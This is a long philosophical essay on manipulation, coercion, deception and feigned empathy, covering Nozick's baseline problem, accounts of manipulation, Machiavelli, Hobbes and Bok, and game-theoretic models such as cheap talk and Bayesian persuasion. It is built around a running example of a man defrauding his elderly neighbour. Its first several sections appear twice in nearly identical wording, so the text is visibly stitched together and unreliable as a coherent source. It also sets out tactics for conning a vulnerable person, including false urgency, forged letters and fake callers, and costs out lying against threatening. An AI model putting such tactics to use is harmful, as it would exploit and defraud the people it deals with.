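# Deception, coercion and feigned empathy as ways of manipulating people

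## What are manipulation, deception, coercion and empathy?

Manipulation means steering what someone believes, feels or chooses by means other than honest reasoning. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, dates the first recorded use of the word in this sense in English to 1828 and the first philosophical papers on its meaning to the 1970s. Many philosophers came to the subject through consent, because a patient's agreement to an operation seems worth less if somebody manipulated the patient into giving it.

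Accounts of manipulation usually contrast it with other kinds of influence. Rational persuasion is influence by reasons and evidence that the speaker thinks are good. Coercion is getting someone to act by threatening or imposing a penalty if they do not. Deception is intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief, by lying or other means.

Suppose a man wants his elderly neighbor to sign her savings over to him, and he has no honest argument that would persuade her. He can threaten to hurt her unless she signs. He can tell her that her bank is about to fail and that her money will be safe only in his account. Or he can visit her every afternoon, ask about her late husband, hold her hand when she cries, and let her conclude that he cares for her like a son.

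### Coercion and the baseline problem

Kiener's *Coercion* distinguishes physical coercion, which works on the body, from volitional coercion, which works on the will. The man uses physical coercion if he grips the neighbour's wrist and drags the pen across the paper, and volitional coercion if he gets her to sign by threatening her. Philosophers have mostly concentrated on threats since Robert Nozick's 1969 essay on coercion, whose conditions the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* sets out in simplified form. Under these conditions, the man coerces the neighbour if and only if all of the following are true. He aims to stop her from keeping her savings. He tells her that if she keeps them, he will do something that makes keeping them less attractive to her than giving them up. She finds this credible. She gives them up, partly to make the harm less likely.

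So a threat she defies is only attempted coercion, and the grip on her wrist is not coercion at all. The legal philosopher Grant Lamond rejects both conclusions. He counts force as a means of coercion, and he treats coercion as a technique that someone can use without success. Anderson (2010), in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, also departs from Nozick's view, which he calls the "pressure" approach because it is based on the pressure that threats put on the will. He defines coercion by what the coercer does, which is to use a large difference in power to limit what another person can do.

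A threat such as "Give me your purse or I will hurt you" has the same form as an offer such as "Pay me and I will send you on holiday", since each tells the listener how the speaker will respond to either choice she makes. The usual way to distinguish them is that a threat makes the listener worse off and an offer does not. This requires a point of comparison, which Nozick calls the baseline. To apply the test, we compare the outcome the listener likes less with what would normally happen. The robber's victim likes less the outcome in which she keeps her purse and gets hurt. Normally she would keep her purse without being hurt, so the robber is making a threat. The travel agent's customer likes less the outcome in which she stays at home, but going without a free holiday is normal, so the agent is making an offer.

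"Normally" can refer to what usually happens or to what ought to happen, and Nozick devised a case in which the two meanings give different answers. A slave owner beats his slave every morning for no reason. One day he says that he will skip the next beating if, and only if, the slave does a certain thing. This is an offer compared with what usually happens but a threat compared with what morality requires, and it is surely a threat. Nozick's rule for such conflicts is to use whichever course of events the recipient prefers as the baseline, and the slave prefers the one without beatings.

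The conflict can also run the other way. Suppose the man has done the neighbour's shopping for years, unpaid, and now tells her he will stop unless she signs. This is a threat when compared with what usually happens, because she would lose his help, but not when compared with what he owes her, which may be nothing. Nozick's rule makes it a threat because she prefers the course of events in which the shopping continues. Alan Wertheimer, whose 1987 book on coercion became the standard starting point for later work, would probably disagree. On his test, a proposal is a threat only if it would leave the recipient worse off than she ought to be, and it coerces her only if she has no reasonable choice but to give in. By this standard, the man is not threatening her unless years of dependence have given her some claim on his help.

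Moralised baselines like Wertheimer's fit badly with justified coercion. A police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" makes a legitimate threat, but most people would still say that the officer coerces the gunman. Kiener reports this as a main argument for accounts that leave morality out. Joel Feinberg's account is one of them, and it allows even offers to be coercive. If a millionaire will pay for a child's life-saving treatment only if the mother sleeps with him, he coerces her on Feinberg's view, although he did nothing to cause her need. The choice of baseline makes no difference in the plainest cases. A threat to beat a woman if she keeps her savings is coercive whether the baseline is set by custom or by morality, because she would not be beaten under either. The choice matters for threats like the one about the shopping, which are common wherever one person depends on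 another's goodwill.

### Four accounts of manipulation

Philosophers usually use "manipulation" in a narrow sense, to mean some of the influence that is not force, coercion or honest reasoning. Not all such influence counts. Someone who dresses well for a job interview is neither threatening the interviewers nor reasoning with them, but few people would call this manipulation. The main accounts of manipulation are attempts to specify which part of this influence does count.

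One old idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that this is too narrow if taken strictly, since even a guilt trip leaves the victim deliberating, and too broad if taken loosely. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum made the idea more precise in 2019, writing that "manipulation is hidden influence", meaning influence that the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. For example, a surgeon who wants a patient to agree to an operation can mention a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% fatality rate. Some evidence suggests that more patients then agree, and they may not notice that the wording affected their decision.

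But much manipulation is done openly. *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?* (Cohen, 2023) describes a mother who objects to a trivial decision about her daughter's own life by asking how her daughter can do this to her after all the hardship of raising her. The daughter sees exactly what her mother is doing, and it works anyway. Radim Bělohrad argues that manipulation still always involves concealment, because the manipulator hides an intention even when the influence itself is open. That seems wrong for a teenager who nags for a new phone, since the intention is obvious.

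The trickery account, which Robert Noggle proposed in 1996, defines manipulation as trying to make someone's beliefs, desires, emotions or attention fall short of certain standards. A belief should be true, an emotion should fit the situation, and attention should go to what matters for the choice. Deception is the special case in which the faulty state is a false belief. Anne Barnhill's later version adds that the shortfall is typically not in the target's interest. Iago is the stock example, since he gives Othello unwarranted suspicions and irrational emotions as well as false beliefs. The neighbour's growing attachment to the man next door would also count, because he does nothing to deserve it.

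Cohen offers a counterexample to this, in which a shrewd beggar follows a family until they enter a shop selling expensive chocolates, and only then asks the father for money. The father already has his hand in his pocket. His children are watching, and he wants them to learn that the needy come first. He gives, acting on his own values, without any false belief or misplaced feeling. Cohen still thinks the beggar manipulated him. A defender of Noggle could answer that the beggar just timed an honest request well, and I think the case is less decisive than Cohen supposes.

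## What are manipulation, deception, coercion and empathy?

Manipulating someone means steering what they believe, feel or choose by means other than honest reasoning. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, dates the first recorded use of "manipulation" in this sense in English to 1828, and the first philosophical papers on its meaning to the 1970s. Much of the early interest came from medical ethics, because a patient's consent to an operation seems worth less if someone manipulated them into giving it.

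Philosophers usually explain manipulation by contrasting it with other kinds of influence. Rational persuasion is influencing someone with reasons and evidence that the speaker thinks are good. Coercion is getting someone to act by threatening or imposing a penalty if they do not. Deception is intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief, by lying or other means.

Suppose a man wants the elderly woman next door to sign her savings over to him, and he has no honest argument that would persuade her. He can threaten to hurt her unless she signs. He can tell her that her bank is about to fail and that her money will be safe only in his account. Or he can visit her every afternoon, ask about her late husband, hold her hand when she cries, and let her conclude that he cares for her like a son.

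### Coercion and the baseline problem

Kiener's *Coercion* distinguishes physical coercion, which works on the body, from volitional coercion, which works on the will. The man uses physical coercion if he grips the neighbour's wrist and drags the pen across the paper, and volitional coercion if he gets her to sign it herself by telling her what will happen unless she does. Philosophers have mostly concentrated on threats since Robert Nozick's 1969 essay on coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* sets out a simplified version of Nozick's conditions, under which the man coerces the neighbour if and only if all of the following are true: he aims to stop her from keeping her savings; he tells her that if she keeps them, he will do something that makes keeping them less attractive to her than giving them up; she finds this credible; and she gives them up, partly to make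 the harm less likely.

It follows that a threat she defies is only attempted coercion, and the grip on her wrist is not coercion. Grant Lamond rejects both results. He counts force as a means of coercion and treats coercion as a technique that a person can use unsuccessfully. Anderson (2010), in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, also departs from Nozick's approach, which he calls the "pressure" approach because it focuses on the pressure that threats put on the will. He defines coercion in terms of the coercer, who uses a large difference in power to limit what the other person can do.

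A threat and an offer can have the same form. "Give me your purse or I will hurt you" and "Pay me and I will send you on holiday" both tell the listener what the speaker will do if she acts one way and what he will do if she acts the other. The two are usually distinguished by whether the proposal makes the listener worse off, as a threat does and an offer does not. This test needs a point of comparison, which Nozick calls the baseline. It compares the outcome the listener likes less with the way things would normally go. For the robber's victim, that outcome is keeping her purse and getting hurt. People normally keep their purses without getting hurt, so the robber is making a threat. For the travel agent's customer, the less attractive outcome is staying at home. People normally go without holidays they haven't paid for, so the travel agent is making an offer.

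"Normally" can refer to what usually happens or to what ought to happen, and Nozick devised a case in which the two give different answers. A slave owner beats his slave every morning for no reason. One day he says he will skip the next beating if, and only if, the slave does a certain thing. This is an offer compared with what usually happens but a threat compared with what morality requires, and "threat" is surely the right verdict. Nozick's rule for such conflicts is to use as the baseline whichever course of events the recipient prefers, and the slave prefers the one without beatings.

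The conflict can also run the other way. Suppose the man has done the neighbour's shopping for years, unpaid, and now tells her he will stop unless she signs. He is threatening her if his proposal is compared with what usually happens, since she would lose his help, but not if it is compared with what he owes her, which may be nothing. Nozick's rule makes it a threat, because she prefers the course of events in which the shopping continues. Alan Wertheimer, whose 1987 book became the starting point for later work, would probably disagree. On his test, a proposal is a threat only if it would leave the recipient worse off than she ought to be, and it coerces her only if she has no reasonable choice but to give in. By that test the man does not coerce her, unless years of dependence have given her some claim on his help.

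Moralised baselines like Wertheimer's have trouble accounting for justified coercion. A police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" makes a legitimate threat, but most people would still say that the officer coerces the gunman. Kiener reports this as an argument for accounts that leave morality out. One of these is Joel Feinberg's, on which even offers can coerce. If a millionaire will pay for a child's life-saving treatment only if the mother sleeps with him, Feinberg's view is that he coerces her, although he did nothing to bring about her need. The clearest cases count as coercion on any of these accounts, since custom and morality both condemn beating a woman for keeping her savings. The choice of baseline matters for threats more like the one about the shopping, which can arise wherever one person depends on another's goodwill.

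### Four accounts of manipulation

Philosophers usually use "manipulation" in a narrow sense, for some of the influence that involves neither force (including threats) nor honest reasoning. Not all such influence counts. Someone who dresses well for a job interview is neither threatening the interviewers nor reasoning with them, but few people would call this manipulation. The main accounts try to say which influence of this kind is manipulation.

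One old idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that a strict reading of this idea covers too little, since even the victim of a guilt trip still deliberates, while a loose reading covers too much. In 2019, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum made the idea more exact by defining manipulation as "hidden influence", meaning influence that the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. For example, a surgeon who wants a patient to agree to an operation can mention a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% fatality rate. Some evidence suggests that more patients then agree, and they may not notice that the wording affected their decision.

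Much manipulation happens openly. Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, describes a mother who reproaches her daughter over a trivial decision about the daughter's own life, asking how she can do this to her after all the hardship of raising her. The daughter sees exactly what her mother is doing, but it works anyway. Radim Bělohrad argues that manipulation still involves concealment, because the manipulator always hides an intention, even if the influence itself is open. That seems wrong for a teenager who nags for a new phone, since the teenager's intention is obvious.

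Under the trickery account, which Robert Noggle proposed in 1996, manipulating someone means trying to make their mental states, such as beliefs, desires and emotions, fall short of the standards for those states. A belief should be true, an emotion should fit the situation, and attention should go to what matters for the choice. Deception is the special case in which the faulty state is a false belief. Anne Barnhill's later version adds that the shortfall is typically not in the target's interest. Iago is the standard example, since he gives Othello unwarranted suspicions and irrational emotions along with false beliefs. The neighbour's growing attachment to the man next door would also count, because he does nothing to deserve it.

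Cohen's counterexample to Noggle's view is a shrewd beggar who follows a family until they enter a shop selling expensive chocolates, and only then asks the father for money. The father already has his hand in his pocket, his children are watching, and he wants them to learn that the needy come first. He gives, acting on his own values and without any false belief or misplaced feeling. Cohen still thinks the beggar manipulated him. A defender of Noggle could answer that the beggar merely timed an honest request well, so the case is less decisive than Cohen supposes.

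On another model, manipulation is pressure too weak to count as coercion, such as nagging or sulking. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave an early version in 1986. In their example, a physician lets a patient know that refusing a drug will upset the physician. The patient remains unconvinced that the drug is the best course but takes it, because refusing would be awkward and might spoil the relationship. The model cannot account for all manipulation, since a person who lists options in a certain order, knowing that the order affects the choice, manipulates without applying pressure. Most writers who favour the model claim only that pressure is one way to manipulate.

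Manipulation and coercion also don't fit neatly on a single scale of pressure. Cohen compares a gang member who threatens to beat you unless you hand over your shoes with a bored rich man who offers you a million dollars for them on the spot. Only the gang member is coercing you, even though the million dollars may well be harder to resist.

Joel Rudinow had already combined the two models in 1978, arguing that a manipulator either deceives the target or plays on some supposed weakness that will make the target unable to resist. This account covers both Iago and the sulking friend, but it also counts every deception aimed at someone's behaviour as manipulation. Cohen argues against this with the case of a grumpy man who is asked the way to the market and says "No clue!" to avoid a conversation. The man lies to the passer-by, but he doesn't influence the passer-by's mind in any way that resembles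 manipulation.

Greenspan thinks manipulation tends to involve elements of both coercion and deception. Tom Sawyer, who has a fence to whitewash, feigns enthusiasm for the job until his friends pay to do it for him. He misleads them about his feelings, and he also arranges for them to feel envy or frustrated curiosity unless they join in, which is a sort of threat. The prospect of missing out would have troubled them less if they had known he had planned it. The difficulty with this view is that manipulation can also involve only one of these elements. Teenagers can pressure a friend to smoke without giving the friend any false beliefs.

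Noggle has since tried to explain trickery and pressure in the same way. He now argues that pressure manipulates people by getting them to act against their own better judgement, so the target makes a mistake in both cases. Barnhill's example of a camping trip is a problem for this account. Two parents are discussing whether to go camping, and the one in favour calls out to the children to ask who wants to go. When the children cheer, the other parent gives in, correctly judging that the trip is better than disappointing them, and so makes no mistake. Cohen concludes that manipulation has no strict definition, only a cluster of typical features such as getting inside the target's head, exploiting a weakness and lacking transparency. The man's pretended devotion has all of these. If he lets the neighbour see that his visits might stop, he adds pressure.

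### Why threats usually fall outside, and when to let them in

Joseph Raz gave the best-known reason for keeping coercion separate. He wrote that "manipulation, unlike coercion, does not interfere with a person's options"; it perverts the way the person reaches decisions, forms preferences or adopts goals. The man's threat removes the neighbour's option of keeping her money and staying unharmed. Her judgement may be perfectly sound when she signs, since signing may now be the sensible thing to do. The lie about the bank leaves her options unchanged but misleads her about them.

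The contrast is useful but does not always hold. The parent who calls out to the children also changes the options, because nobody can stay at home without disappointing them. Cohen also notes that "If you don't accept that job offer, I will leave you!" can be an honest warning about a consequence, manipulative pressure or a threat, depending on how the two people interpret each other.

Threats do not count as manipulation in Raz's sense, so comparing how effectively threats and lies manipulate people requires a wider definition. In this wider sense, manipulation is any steering of a person that does not respect their judgement. The threat to the neighbour counts because it makes her judgement about her own money irrelevant, and the lie counts because it gives her false information to judge by. Honest argument does not count. The evolutionary psychologist David Buss uses "manipulation" more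 or less as a synonym for influence, which would erase the difference between advising the neighbour and robbing her. Counting both threats and lies as manipulation leaves open whether deceiving someone is worse than coercing them.

### Where deception begins and ends

Lies are the simplest deceptions, but gestures and true sentences can deceive too. In Kant's example, a man packs his suitcase in view of others so that they will think he is going on a journey. In Cohen's, someone who wrongly believes it is Wednesday asks whether Nicky is at home and is told that Nicky is not at home on Wednesdays. Silence is harder to classify. Thomas Carson holds that withholding information can deceive if there is a clear expectation, a promise or a professional duty to provide it. Otherwise, silence may only keep a person ignorant. If the neighbour hears a false rumour that her bank is failing, her financial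 adviser may deceive her by saying nothing, but a stranger on the bus who keeps quiet does not.

Carson defines deception, roughly, as intentionally causing someone to believe a falsehood, or to go on believing it, without believing it oneself. Cohen (2017), in *Manipulation and Deception*, argues that this is too broad. A drug company makes its tranquillisers blue because people associate blue with calm, and buyers come to think the pills are stronger than a rival's otherwise identical orange ones. A seller makes a house smell of fresh pine, and buyers overestimate its value. Both intentionally produce a false belief, but a colour or a smell asserts nothing, so it cannot be untruthful. Cohen calls this non-deceptive manipulation that causes false beliefs. It disrupts people's judgement without giving them false information, whereas deception convinces people of a falsehood by giving them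 false information, which they may be judging well.

Cohen counts the suitcase as deception because onlookers can read a message in it. By the same test, the man manipulates his neighbour without deceiving her if he brings fresh bread so that her kitchen smells of home and she feels safe with him. If he forces tears at her husband's photograph, he deceives her, since people ordinarily take tears to mean that someone is moved. A warm tone of voice could be deceptive or not. People owe one another no general account of their motives, and Cohen denies that hiding an intention is deceptive in itself, so the man's silence about the money does not count as deception on its own. The broad definition is enough for comparing lies with threats, because a lie about a bank is deception under both definitions, but the narrow one matters more for displays of feeling.

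### Empathy and concern

A crude threat requires little knowledge of its target, but to win the neighbour's trust the man has to know much more about her, including what she misses and what comforts her. Knowing what another person thinks or feels is called cognitive empathy, or perspective-taking. Affective empathy is feeling something like what another person feels because they feel it, as when her grief makes him sad.

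Emotional contagion is catching a feeling from someone's face, voice or manner, without necessarily knowing whose feeling it was or what it was about. Greenspan describes a colleague who seeks your approval for administrative plans just before you have to teach. The colleague's visible agitation spreads to you even after you have learned to expect the trick. Concern, which some writers call sympathy or fellow-feeling, is being motivated by another person's good. Someone concerned for the neighbour would want her to keep her savings, whether or not her sadness made him sad.

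Feigned empathy is a display of affective empathy or concern by someone who does not feel it. The man may really understand the neighbour's loneliness, but he fakes his sorrow at her husband's photograph and his wish for her to be all right. Whether he could understand her loneliness so well and remain unmoved is a question for psychology.

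## Why might deception cost less than a threat, and when does it cost more?

A man who wants his neighbour's savings can threaten her or lie to her, and both are manipulation in the broad sense. Writers on politics and war compared the two methods centuries before philosophers tried to define manipulation. Some thought lying was more efficient, at least for people who start with little.

### Machiavelli, Hobbes and Bok

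Niccolò Machiavelli argues in his *Discourses on Livy*, in a chapter called *That men rise from humble to high fortunes rather by fraud*, that almost nobody rises from a low position to a high one without force or fraud, unless they inherit the position or receive it as a gift. He claims that fraud alone is often enough, but force alone never is. His examples include Philip of Macedon, Agathocles of Sicily and Giovanni Galeazzo, who tricked his uncle Bernabò out of the government of Lombardy. He adds that states use the same methods until they are powerful enough to rely on strength. His argument is therefore partly about resources, because people can deceive others without having soldiers.

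Machiavelli's evidence doesn't justify his confidence. He draws on the lives of people who succeeded, and ambitious liars who failed early are seldom written about. Agathocles is also an odd example to use in arguing that fraud alone can be enough, because he needed force as well. Machiavelli himself says in *The Prince* that Agathocles called the senators of Syracuse to a meeting, as if to discuss public business, and then had his soldiers kill them.

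The same chapter of the *Discourses* gives an example of how deception can harm the deceiver later. The Romans called the Latins their companions and used Latin arms to conquer the surrounding peoples. This made Rome so strong that the Latins were really its subjects. The Latins realised this only after Rome had defeated the Samnites twice. They then formed a league with the Campanians and Rome's own colonies in Latium and went to war against Rome. Machiavelli tells the story in praise of Roman cunning, but Rome could withstand the discovery only because it was by then strong enough to win the war.

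Machiavelli is more even-handed in chapter 18 of *The Prince*, where he advises a prince to imitate both the fox and the lion, because a lion can't protect itself from traps and a fox can't protect itself from wolves. He still thinks the princes who best imitated the fox did best, and he gives two reasons why their deceptions succeeded. The first is that people are so absorbed in their immediate needs that a deceiver will always find someone to deceive. His main example is Pope Alexander VI, who swore great oaths, broke them and still found people to believe him. The second is that most people see a prince only from a distance, and the few who know what he is really like don't dare to contradict the majority, who are backed by the state. This second reason applies only to liars who already hold power.

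Deception can also help the strong against opponents who match their strength. In *Deceit in War and Trade*, William Ian Miller gives the example of a very powerful player in sport who can win by charging straight ahead. Sooner or later he meets someone equally powerful, and then the player who can feint wins.

In the chapter of *Leviathan* (1651) called *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind as Concerning Their Felicity and Misery*, Thomas Hobbes imagines life without a government, in which people try to make themselves safe by mastering others "by force, or wiles". He calls force and fraud the cardinal virtues of war, without ranking them. But strength doesn't guarantee safety, he argues, because the weakest person can kill the strongest by joining forces with others or by plotting in secret, and strength is of little use to someone who doesn't know whom to fear. Joining forces requires trust,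 however, and two chapters later Hobbes argues that no group will knowingly accept a person who thinks it reasonable to break agreements. Someone with a reputation for fraud may therefore have to do without allies.

In *Lying* (1978), Sissela Bok gave a psychological reason for deception's advantage. She regards deceit and violence as the two forms of deliberate assault on human beings. Mahon (2024), in *Why deception is worse than coercion*, quotes her as writing that "deceit controls more subtly, for it works on belief as well as action". Her example is Othello, a general whom few people would dare to attack by force. His ensign Iago gets him to destroy his wife and himself by lying to him. Joseph Betz objected that lying is only metaphorically a kind of force. He seems right, but Bok's observation about control doesn't depend on that comparison, since Iago got Othello to kill Desdemona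 without having any means of forcing him.

Iago's lies also put him in danger, though. Othello seizes him and threatens to make him suffer unless he proves his accusation, so Iago uses a handkerchief that his wife Emilia picked up as evidence. Emilia later works out what he did and exposes him. He kills her, but too late to silence her, and the play ends with him a prisoner facing torture.

### What a threat costs

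According to the economist Emir Kamenica (2019), we can change what people do by changing their incentives, for example with payments or threats of violence, by making an action easier for them, or by giving them information. A lie is a dishonest version of the last of these. The Ribbonfarm blog essay *The Strategy of (Subversive) Conflict* draws a contrast much like Raz's, between changing the facts and changing how the target perceives them.

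To change the facts with a threat, the man next door needs the power to hurt his neighbour or take away something she would hate to lose. If she can lock her door and ring her son, he has nothing to threaten her with.

She also has to believe that he would carry out the threat. Even if he has the power to, hurting her after she has refused doesn't get him the savings, and it may get him arrested. If she realizes this beforehand, she may conclude that he won't do it. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the classic study of threats, Thomas Schelling looked at how people make their threats believable by making it hard for themselves to back down. For example, they can publicly stake their reputation on the threat, or let someone else decide whether to carry it out. Such commitments are risky because they bind people even when they would rather give way.

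Then he has to watch her. If he orders her to transfer the money on Monday and tell nobody, he can check the transfer once, but he has to keep checking that she hasn't talked. Meanwhile, she has good reason to look for a way out. She knows he is trying to force her, so she can record him, hide some of the money, or sign and then go to the police. Even if she complies, she will probably do no more than she has to.

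Finally, he may have to punish her. Schelling observed that a threat is costly when it fails, while a promise is costly when it succeeds. Suppose that rewarding someone and punishing them would each cost 50, and that 80% of people comply either way. Promising the reward then costs 40 on average, because the reward is due in 80% of cases. Threatening the punishment costs only 10, because punishment is needed in only 20%. If only 20% complied, the figures would be reversed. So a threat should cost less than a promise for someone who expects to get his way, as long as the other costs of threatening are small.

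### What a lie costs

A liar can do without most of this, but he needs to know more about his target. The story about the failing bank will work only if the neighbour thinks banks can fail, trusts the man's word over the cashier's and doesn't have a nephew at the head office who could contradict it. The man needs a model of her, meaning a good enough idea of what she already believes and how she will react to his story.

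The man needs a more elaborate model of his neighbour if she is modelling him too. Ribbonfarm describes the Russian theory of reflexive control, in which you give an opponent information that leads her to choose, apparently freely, what you have already chosen for her. The theory assigns a side degree zero if it ignores how its opponent behaves, degree one if it models the opponent but assumes that the opponent isn't modelling it, and degree two if it accounts for the opponent's own first-degree model. The man needs only the first degree to fool a trusting neighbour. If she suspects that he is after her money, he also has to work out which story she expects from him and tell her a different one.

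The lie also has to survive checking, unless the target acts before she checks. Masters, Kuhn and Luff compiled 21 factors that contribute to deceiving people, and *Inside Deception* (2026) reports on a workshop where researchers in fields such as cybersecurity, marketing and psychology examined them. Five of the factors appeared mainly to conceal the truth, six to produce false beliefs, and ten to trigger hasty action. It makes sense that nearly half the factors encourage haste if checking is one of the liar's main dangers. The man could hurry his neighbour by saying that the bank will close its doors tomorrow. These figures count kinds of tactic and don't measure how often people use each one or how well it works.

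The workshop concentrated on urgency or scarcity, and on falsehoods delivered through several channels. Using several channels can mislead even a target who checks. If the neighbour gets a forged letter about the bank and then a call from a fake cashier, she may think that two independent sources agree. But the man must then forge a letter, trust an accomplice, and make sure the two stories match.

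Deception takes continuing effort because the liar has to keep his story consistent. When the bank is still open the following week, the man has to explain why in a way that fits everything he said before. An honest adviser has an easier time because true statements are already consistent with one another.

Some deceptions are expensive to set up. Ribbonfarm quotes an account of Andrés Sepúlveda, who says he secretly manipulated a Mexican election. He describes spending $50,000 on phone-hacking software, running 30,000 automated accounts, and using fake Twitter profiles that had been maintained for at least a year to make them believable. The essay calls his claims murky, so the figures may not be reliable. But the costs he describes are mostly fixed. Once the accounts exist, misleading another thousand voters costs very little, and the costs change again if software can hold the conversations.

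In return, the liar gets a willing target. If the neighbour believes the story, she goes to the bank herself, fills in the forms, hurries the staff along and argues with anyone who tries to stop her. The man doesn't have to watch her, because she now wants to move the money. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) discusses Robert Goodin's theory that manipulation in its strongest sense happens invisibly, diverting people from what they would otherwise have decided. That doesn't fit open manipulation such as nagging, but it explains much of why lies can take less effort than threats, since people don't resist an influence they haven't noticed.

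### An illustration with numbers

In a made-up example of how these costs add up, a threat and a lie would each get the man what he wants 80% of the time, so only their costs differ.

| | Threat | Lie |
|---|---|---|
| Cost he always pays | Watching: 10 | Preparation: 3 |
| Cost he pays only if things go wrong | Punishment: 20% × 50 = 10 | Discovery: 20% × 40 = 8 |
| Average cost of retaliation | 5 | Included in the discovery loss |
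| Total | 25 | 11 |

The threat costs more than twice as much as the lie. If the savings are worth 100 to the man, he gains 55 on average by threatening (80 minus 25) and 69 by lying (80 minus 11). He would still do as well by lying as by threatening if the lie worked only 66% of the time.

The chance of discovery differs from the chance of failure, although both are 20% here. The neighbour might doubt the story about the bank and keep her money without concluding that the man lied. Or she might hand over the money and discover the lie a year later.

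The lie loses its advantage as discovery becomes more likely. Its cost is 3 plus 40 times the chance of discovery, so it matches the threat's cost of 25 when the chance is 0.55. Above that, the threat costs less. The same can happen when discovery is unlikely but disastrous. With the chance still at 0.2, the two methods cost the same if the loss from discovery is 110. A doctor or a banker could easily lose that much, because their whole living depends on people's trust.

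The threat would cost the man slightly less than the lie if he didn't need to spend anything on watching and had no reason to fear retaliation, because his only cost would be the 10 for punishment. Few private individuals are in that position, but a dictator with a standing police force, or an interrogator whose prisoner can't leave the room, already has much of the watching in place.

Repetition hurts the liar in particular. If the chance of discovery is 0.2 each time and the occasions are independent, the chance of getting through five lies undiscovered is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Five separate lies still cost less on average than five separate threats, at 55 compared with 125. But lying can cost more if one discovery exposes the other lies. Suppose the man tells the same neighbour five lies, and catching him in one leads her to re-examine the rest, so that he loses 40 on each. He then has a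 67% chance of losing 200. Adding 15 for preparation brings the average cost to about 149, which is more than the five threats.

It is a strong assumption that the chance of being caught in one lie is independent of the lies before it. A target who has caught someone lying once will check more carefully, while one who has believed him for years may stop checking. Pope Alexander's success, if Machiavelli reports it correctly, suggests that a known liar can carry on if he keeps finding people who need something from him. The man next door has only one neighbour with savings, so if she catches him he can't start again with another.

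A gangster uses up resources each time he carries out a threat, but he also builds a reputation that makes the next shopkeeper more likely to believe him. A successful lie brings the liar no such reputation, because it succeeds only if nobody knows about it. He can build a false reputation for honesty, but he loses it when someone finds him out.

### Listeners who expect a lie

In the illustration, the lie works 80% of the time whatever the neighbour knows about con men, but real people adjust to the liars they expect to meet. Little (2023) surveys economic models of the extreme case, in which the listener adjusts perfectly because she understands the speaker's strategy and updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

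The simplest of these models concern cheap talk, which means statements that cost nothing to make and that the listener can't verify. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard analysis in 1982. For example, a car owner might want to spend exactly what her car needs, while her mechanic always wants her to spend £100 more. The car needs between £0 and £1,000 of work, with every amount equally likely, and only the mechanic knows the figure. If the owner believed whatever number he gave, he would always add £100. Knowing this, she would subtract £100, so he would add £200, and so on. She therefore can't rely on any exact figure he gives.

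The owner can still believe vaguer statements. Suppose the mechanic can say only that the job is small, meaning under £300, or large, meaning more. The owner spends the average for the category, which is £150 for a small job and £650 for a large one. If the car needs exactly £300, the mechanic would like her to spend £400, which is halfway between £150 and £650, so he doesn't mind which he says. If it needs less, he prefers "small", and if it needs more, he prefers "large". He therefore has no reason to lie, and the owner has no reason to disbelieve him. In the standard version of the model, where each person's loss is the square of the error, he can't convey any more information than this. If he wanted her to spend £250 too much, she couldn't believe anything he said.

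The mechanic's bias doesn't earn him anything on average. The owner spends £150 in 30% of cases and £650 in the other 70%, which averages £500, the amount an average car needs. Her suspicion hurts him even when he isn't lying. He would be better off if he could bind himself to tell the truth, because she would then spend £100 less than he wants every time, instead of missing his target by up to £450.

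A speaker can do better if he controls what evidence the listener gets. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and she minds both kinds of mistake equally. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses what investigation to carry out, the judge knows what he chose, and he must report the result honestly.

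In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, the judge convicts if she thinks guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Without any evidence, she thinks there is a 30% chance of guilt, so she acquits everyone. If the investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts the 30% who are guilty. The prosecutor can raise this to 60% by choosing an investigation that incriminates all of the guilty and some of the innocent.

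In a group of 100 defendants, suppose 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent. An incriminating result will convince the judge as long as at least half of the people who get one are guilty. So the prosecutor can design the investigation to incriminate all 30 guilty people and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge correctly concludes that each of these 60 defendants has a 50% chance of being guilty, and convicts them. She acquits the other 40, who are certainly innocent. She convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that only 30% are guilty.

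The prosecutor hasn't fooled her on average. She assigns a 50% chance of guilt in 60 cases and 0% in 40, which averages 30%, the true figure. She is also no better or worse off than if she had never heard from him, so the prosecutor gets all the benefit of the investigation. She would have decided 70 cases correctly by acquitting everyone, and she still decides 70 correctly by convicting 30 guilty people and acquitting 40 innocent ones.

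It also follows that the prosecutor can't get convictions in more than 60% of cases unless the judge gets something wrong. The judge's belief that the defendant is guilty has to average 30% across cases, and she convicts only when it is at least 50%. If she convicted in 70% of cases, the average would be at least 35%, which is too high.

Suppose she thinks the investigation incriminates 3/7 of the innocent, but he has secretly changed it to incriminate 5/7. The results now count against 30 guilty and 50 innocent people, and she convicts all 80. She still thinks each has a 50% chance of being guilty, although the true figure is 37.5%. If he makes the investigation incriminate everyone, she convicts all 100. This is deception, because the extra convictions depend on her misunderstanding what he is doing. It can also be noticed, since an experienced judge should expect incriminating results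 in 60% of cases and may start to wonder about the investigations if she sees them in 80%.

The two could also start with different beliefs. *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* (Ricardo Alonso and Odilon Câmara, 2016) gives conditions under which a speaker can gain for almost every pair of starting beliefs, even if he could gain nothing when the two beliefs were the same. In the courtroom example, suppose the judge starts out thinking that 40% of defendants are guilty, while the true figure is 30%. Incriminating results will then convince her even if she knows that the investigation incriminates two thirds of the innocent, and she convicts about 77% of defendants. The prosecutor doesn't have to lie about his methods, because her starting belief is already in his favour.

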